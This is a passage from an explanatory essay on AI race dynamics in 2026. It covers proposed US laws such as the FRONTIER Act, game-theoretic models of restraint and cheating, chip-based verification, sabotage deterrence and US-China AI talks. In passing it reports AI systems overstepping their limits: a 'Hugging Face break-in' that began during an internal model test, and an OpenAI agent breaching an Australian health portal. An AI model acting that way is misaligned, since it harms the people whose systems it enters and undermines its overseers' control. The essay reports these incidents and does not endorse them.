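Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes a version that would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo yearly audits. The very largest would also have to hire a government-licensed private verifier with access to their records at any time. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use, so the bill would cover dangers that arise before release.

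Verifiers would judge whether a developer had taken enough precautions for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard corrects for the safety externality if verifiers count harm to everyone. The firm in the first section would fail because its release had a benefit of 10 and an expected loss of 50.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico revealed on October 16, would make it harder to stop a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, and no other part of the government could act. The risk would have to be imminent and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

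Emergency powers like these do little about smaller shortcuts, such as cutting two weeks from testing, which may raise the risk without making a disaster imminent. Audits and minimum standards would have more effect on a race. The AI Kill Switch Act also might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which began inside a test of an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to other people and incidents outside structured testing.

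The daily fines may also be too low. At $1 million a day, a developer that launched six weeks early would owe $42 million. That is less than half a percent of the minimum $10 billion a company must have spent on AI development in three years to count as very large under the FRONTIER Act. A fine based on worldwide sales, as in the EU, scales better with what a company can gain.

Lawmakers also disagree about whether federal law should override state laws. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from adding duties on frontier safety, audits and incident reports. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered an earlier draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. On November 19, Trahan released an outline under which stricter state laws would survive, but has not yet released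 the new text.

### Capture, ageing rules and moving abroad

Large companies may shape the rules to suit themselves, which economists call regulatory capture. Executives reportedly persuaded Trump to delay the June order, and Anthropic drafted a bill to regulate its own business. Asking for a law isn't in itself evidence of capture, because a firm that wants to be careful also needs the law to bind its rivals. But Anthropic's draft would suit a large developer in two ways, by letting companies pay their evaluators and by overriding certain state laws, including California's. Its duties would fall on frontier developers, though, so it would not obviously burden small competitors.

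Rules may also become outdated before they do much good. Amodei writes that under Anthropic's own voluntary policies, most of the work could go to requirements that turned out to matter very little, while some of the biggest risks were left out. Outdated laws could take longer to fix, because Congress may need years to make the kind of change a company can make to its own policy in weeks.

Limits based on computing power have the same weakness. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as in the estimate Carlsmith cites, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need an eighth of that in two years. A law with a fixed threshold would then no longer cover it. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold, but its summary doesn't mention a power to lower it.

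Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the same bill for relying on licensed verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law. That should help the law keep up as AI changes. But the more a law leaves to verifiers' judgement, the more a company gains by finding a lenient verifier.

The last objection is that strict rules will send AI development abroad or help foreign rivals. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American limits on releases could let Chinese competitors win. A 30-day review would equal about a sixth of the six- to seven-month American lead, and the delay would be shorter if developers ran the review alongside their own tests.

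A company wouldn't escape rules tied to a market by moving abroad. The EU's law, for example, applies to anyone who sells AI there. But a rule about sales wouldn't stop a company from training a dangerous model elsewhere and using it only internally. The United States has more control over this, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based there. Its laws could end the race between those companies, but not the race with China.

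### When the government is racing too

All these laws depend on the government wanting to restrain the race. If it wants to win, it may exempt itself. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the FRONTIER Act excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

Under the June order, the National Security Agency assesses new models, although it might want their hacking abilities for its own use. Past agencies that had to both promote an industry and keep it safe faced the same conflict. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce, whom the president can fire, would decide whether to stop a model. A president who believed that whoever wins in AI wins overall could have the secretary leave that power unused.

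Courts can more easily stop a government from restricting a company than from using AI recklessly. A developer that receives an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act can challenge it in court, but the bill's summary describes no similar right for someone who thinks a government department is using an unsafe system. American courts generally require a plaintiff to show a personal injury, which is difficult when the danger falls on everyone. Judges also hesitate to overrule the military. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, one court struck down a supply chain designation and another upheld one.

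Congress could set clearer limits. Amodei proposes banning fully autonomous weapons within the United States and placing those used elsewhere under legal authority, perhaps by giving judges or a review panel an "off switch". He would also bar the government from buying Americans' personal data for mass analysis. His company, Anthropic, has an interest in such laws, since similar limits led to its dispute with the Pentagon. But a law would answer the objection that a private company shouldn't decide what the armed forces may do. It would also bind every supplier, so the Pentagon couldn't avoid the limits by switching to a less careful one.

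According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will control both houses from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. To override a veto, they would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Conditions attached to the military budget might be easier to pass, because the president couldn't veto them without also vetoing the money. Committees can also question officials without the president's agreement.

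They would need someone who can inspect the systems. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, is a natural candidate because the president doesn't direct its work. The FRONTIER Act only has it report on the private verifiers. Congress could also let it examine military AI, with security-cleared staff who report to the relevant committees in secret. Such an audit could reveal that officers had stopped overruling their AI adviser, which nobody could learn from the signed orders alone.

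China's courts and legislature answer to the Communist Party, so they couldn't restrain it in the same way. A president could therefore object that a limit on American military AI would bind only the United States. Congress could still justify limits on systems that endanger Americans whatever China does, but to justify other limits, it would need a way to get China to accept limits too.

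## Could rivals hold one another to restraint?

No court can make China or the United States keep a promise to the other. Rival companies answer to a government that can fine them for breaking the law, but until it limits the pace of AI development, they are in much the same position. An agreement between such rivals lasts only while each expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it, and that depends largely on how long cheating could stay secret.

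### How soon would a rival notice?

Suppose two rivals each gain 1 unit of benefit a month while both keep an agreement to show restraint. A side that secretly cheats gains 3 a month until its rival finds out, and nothing after that. Each side values a gain next month at 95% of the same gain this month. Keeping the agreement forever is worth 20. Cheating is worth about 18 if the rival finds out after seven months, and just over 20 if it takes eight. The agreement can therefore hold if each side is sure to catch the other within seven months.

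Impatience makes agreements more fragile. If a rival values next month only 90% as much as this one, cheating is worthwhile when it can stay secret for at least four months. A chief executive who plans to leave soon, or a minister facing an election, may be this impatient.

The example also assumes that a side caught cheating ends up with nothing, but something has to enforce that outcome. If the rival can respond only by racing too, and the cheating side still gets 0.5 a month, five months of secrecy are enough to make cheating worthwhile. If a few months of secret work could win the race outright, no later punishment would matter.

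### Keeping pace with safety research

In *Racing to Ruin*, firms can only stop for good. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which Fudenberg and Koh published in September 2026, lets two firms slow down, pause and start again. Safety research advances at its own steady speed, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger as long as neither firm's AI gets ahead of what safety research can handle. Once the more advanced firm's AI does, a disaster could end both firms' profits, and the risk may grow as that AI gets further ahead of safety research.

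The firms can race, which means always developing at top speed, or they can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research. For example, suppose that a firm's profits grow at 40% a year when it develops at top speed and shrink at 20% a year when its rival does. Safety research moves at half of top speed, and the risk is the same however far ahead of it the firms get. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then give these results:

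| Yearly risk once AI is ahead of safety research | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| **Below 10%** | Racing only |
| **10% to 20%** | Racing or pacing |
| **Above 20%** | Pacing, but not endless racing |

When the risk is low, a firm gains by racing ahead even if its rival then races too. When the risk is high, a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. In the middle range, both firms prefer mutual restraint, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down. An agreement could help most in this range, because it gives each firm a reason to expect restraint from the other.

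Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms give up less growth by waiting for it. If safety research moved at three-quarters of top speed, the two thresholds in the example would fall to 5% and 10%.

When one firm starts behind, pacing requires the laggard to race until it catches up and the leader to eventually wait for it. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but neither Amodei nor President Trump has offered to let China catch up, and both want America to keep its lead. If AI is already far ahead of safety research, the leader may also prefer to keep racing, since waiting would mean giving up too much growth and the danger would continue during the pause.

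### Models that stay inside the company

A company may use a model internally for months before its rivals see what it can do. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it. During the delay, a firm can secretly speed up and build a lead that its rival can't erase after finding out.

Suppose the firms in the example above discount future profits at 30% a year. If the risk is 11% a year, they can sustain pacing only if the delay is less than about six months. At 15%, the limit is about three years, and above 20% they can sustain it whatever the delay. Secrecy is therefore most harmful when the danger is barely large enough to make restraint worthwhile.

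Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside each company could shorten the delay. Amodei also calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. But the evaluators would have to tell the other company, or someone it trusts, when a developer speeds up. Reporting only on accidents and safety practices wouldn't be enough.

The model probably understates the harm from secrecy, because it assumes that a hidden AI poses no danger until it is deployed, but the Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test. The model also assumes that both firms know how far safety research has progressed. OpenAI's outside testers couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, so real companies might sincerely disagree about who had gone beyond what was safe.

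### Pausing together

Companies could instead agree to pause only when somebody finds a dangerous model. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that developers test their most advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or designing biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training it and notify the other companies. They would all pause work on similar models, restrict access to any that customers already use, and stop publishing related research. Each company would resume only after someone investigates the problem and the models meet a safety standard.

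OpenAI alone paused some of its work after the Hugging Face break-in. If this scheme had counted the break-in as a failed test, Anthropic and Google would have had to pause similar work too, so pausing would have put OpenAI at less of a disadvantage.

The companies could join a pausing scheme voluntarily or sign a contract with one another. A contract is stronger, but a company with a very profitable model might pay the penalty and carry on. Alaga and Schuett prefer that all the companies hire the same auditor, which would run the tests, tell everyone when to pause and decide when they could resume. The two researchers want governments to eventually require pauses by law.

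A pause affects competition, so companies may try to misuse it. A leader could report a false alarm to delay its rivals, while a laggard could do so to catch up. Developers might also keep improving their methods on smaller models during the pause, then make a sudden leap when it ended. A single auditor could check for some of this, but one of its decisions could cost companies billions of dollars.

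### Is a joint slowdown legal?

A joint pause could break antitrust law in the United States and the European Union. Alaga and Schuett warn that American courts may not accept public benefit as a defence for an agreement that harms competition.

In his essay of September 12, Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) says the waiver would let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Such a waiver would allow much more than an exchange of test results, because slower development makes customers wait longer for better products.

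On September 18, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mainly when the other companies' leaders publicly backed Amodei's essay on the day it came out. They also cite the employees' July letter as a sign of earlier coordination. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs object to competitors deciding together to slow down, but not to a company doing so on its own for safety.

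The plaintiffs will have to prove there was an agreement, and praising an essay isn't obviously one. OpenAI and Anthropic have since announced delays at different times and for different reasons, which looks more like separate decisions. But even a weak lawsuit could make companies' lawyers wary of useful contact with rivals, such as warning them about a dangerous ability.

The worry about a cartel is reasonable. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that rules on pacing would protect Anthropic and other large companies from newcomers who couldn't afford to comply. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. An evaluator that earns so much from one developer would be a poor judge of when that developer's competitors had to stop.

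A waiver could limit this danger by covering only test results, accidents and the conditions for a pause, while banning discussion of prices. Officials could attend the meetings and publish what the companies agreed. However, an American waiver wouldn't protect the companies from European law. A legal speed limit on every developer would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule rather than making a deal.

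### What inspectors could check

Governments can let their own companies cooperate, but they also need to know what a rival state is doing. Physical things are the easiest to check. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recommend tracking shipments of advanced AI chips, keeping an inventory of them, and building in features that reveal their location. They want to keep chips away from terrorists and smugglers, but governments could use the same records to verify a treaty. Satellites can also spot the largest data centres.

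It is harder to tell what a data centre is doing, because chips that answer customers' questions look the same from outside as chips that train a new model. Inspectors would need access to the computers or to reliable records of their work. Evaluators embedded in companies could do this checking, but a government is unlikely to let a rival's inspectors into a military data centre.

Counting chips can still give inspectors more time to catch a violation. Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, and a state hides 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Those chips would need about nine and a half months to complete a run of that size. With 100,000 hidden chips, it would take 29 days. Inspectors can therefore miss some chips, as long as they find any large hidden cluster before it finishes a banned run.

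Better methods would gradually erode this protection. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every eight months, then after two years the 10,000 hidden chips could reach the same ability in about five weeks. Inspectors can't count ideas, and satellite images may show no sign of a stolen or secretly copied model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often wrong.

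Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI could inspect a rival's code on site and report only whether the project broke the rules, without leaking secrets. They call this speculative. Each government would need to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with the AI. If nobody could check the AI's findings, both governments would also be deferring to it on a question of national survival.

A treaty on chips and large data centres might resemble the naval limits of the 1920s, but a ban on particular AI abilities would be closer to the biological weapons ban, which the Soviet Union secretly broke.

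### Promising not to use an advantage

A state may fear what its rival will do with powerful AI more than the AI itself. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince other states that it would not use AI to threaten their survival, even if it became strong enough to do so. This reassurance is meant to make a rival less likely to start a war to stop the American project, and it might also give the rival less reason to rush its own AI.

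The simplest option is a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. More demanding options would make aggression difficult or impossible. Patell and Guest discuss writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow, using hardware to keep AI from having certain abilities, and changing how the government authorises the use of AI.

Two problems make such promises hard to believe. A country's good behaviour today is weak evidence of what it would do once nobody could resist it, because the gain from breaking its word might then be enormous. Its intentions can also change as its power grows or its leaders change, so even a sincere promise from one president might not reassure a rival about the next.

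But a rival may not need complete reassurance. Suppose it would attack if it saw more than a 30% chance that the United States would use AI to destroy the rival's independence. It thinks there is a 70% chance that AI could give a country the power to do this, a 70% chance that the United States would get that power, and an 80% chance that the United States would then use it. Multiplying these gives 39%, so the rival would attack. If American promises lowered the last figure to 60%, the total would fall to 29%. If the rival were certain that the United States would get that power, promises would have to lower the last figure to 30%.

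These measures restrain how a country uses AI but don't necessarily slow AI development. A government could sincerely promise to respect its neighbours and still lose control of its AI system.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that promises would be enough to restrain rivals. They argue that armed forces want the abilities a voluntary pause would restrict, such as hacking, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They expect rivals to hold each other back with threats instead.

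*Superintelligence Strategy* calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that seeks lasting dominance through AI must expect its rivals to disable the project, because they would be in danger whether it kept control of the AI or lost it. Rivals could start by spying, then use hackers or insiders to corrupt the training data or the model. If that failed, they could attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally the building itself.

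Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the relationship between the leading AI powers, because data centres are hard to protect. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long, and spies and hackers could still get in. To prevent a wider war, they want states to make clear which actions would provoke which responses, to build data centres far from cities, and to allow inspections so that nobody attacks a data centre that only serves ordinary customers.

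In the first example, sabotage could leave a cheating state with nothing. The threat works only if rivals can recognise a dangerous project in time. A nuclear attack is hard to mistake once it lands, but AI improves gradually, so two governments could disagree about when a project had become intolerable. They might also disagree about whether a failed training run was an accident or sabotage.

Patell and Guest point out that researchers differ greatly over how likely a preventive attack is, and place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end. The threat of an attack won't restrain a nuclear-armed state that doesn't believe its rival would dare to carry it out. Patell and Guest also criticise later work co-written by Hendrycks for saying that states can't trust one another with superintelligence, without considering whether they could deliberately build that trust.

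Sabotage could also create new dangers. A secretly corrupted model might become less predictable without becoming less capable, and its owners could deploy it without knowing it was corrupted. States that used sabotage to prevent a race to superintelligence would need better tools for breaking into one another's computers, so they might race to build hacking AI.

### Sharing the benefits

Rivals can also give one another more reason to keep an agreement. In the first example, suppose the leader pays the laggard an extra 0.5 a month as long as it sees no cheating. Restraint would then be worth 30 to the laggard. A laggard that cheated secretly would also collect the 0.5 until the leader found out, but cheating would be worthwhile only if it could stay hidden for 11 months instead of eight, so the leader would have three more months to detect it.

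A share of the benefits also gives the laggard less reason to fear losing, which corresponds to lower enmity in the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model. With a lead of 0.2, lowering enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the leader's safety level from 0.4 to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

The leader has to choose what to share with the laggard. Chips and advanced models are valuable, but they could help the laggard catch up and then leave the agreement. Medicines or a share of AI profits would be safer to give away, but might do little to reassure a government that fears military defeat. The laggard also has to believe any promise of future benefits, since a leader that won the race might no longer need its cooperation. In the AI Futures scenario, over a dozen states reject an American offer of computing power because it would leave them dependent on the United States.

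American policy currently offers China little. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, was the best that Chinese companies could buy under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Commerce Department had also just restricted China's access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. If China already lacks the best chips, the United States can't threaten to punish cheating by withholding them, though it could offer to relax the limits in return for inspections.

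### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed mostly to talk. Their one earlier commitment came in November 2024, when President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) notes that China had never said this before.

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that Xi's September 2026 summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement, but both governments published accounts of what they had settled. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet announcing a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports the same two results. According to Global Times'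 *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue and had already held a first session.

Neither account mentions a limit on AI development, and Trump ruled one out. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he didn't want to open up American technology to China. He put the American lead at a year or more, about twice ChinaTalk's estimate.

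The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a quick warning might stop China from treating it as an attack. Such a breach is plausible, since Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government health portals. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. Congress has not yet passed a law requiring companies to report them.

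In a speech in November, Bessent said he also expected the US and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Such an exchange would be modest but useful groundwork for verification, because inspectors can't enforce a safety standard unless both governments accept the same tests.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. China's version was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's report that Xi urged the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the military commitment.

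TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the commitment would work or how anyone would monitor it. The governments would have to define what counts as a "major" operation and decide how much a person must do. If a signature is enough, a general who approves every plan an AI proposes would satisfy the agreement.
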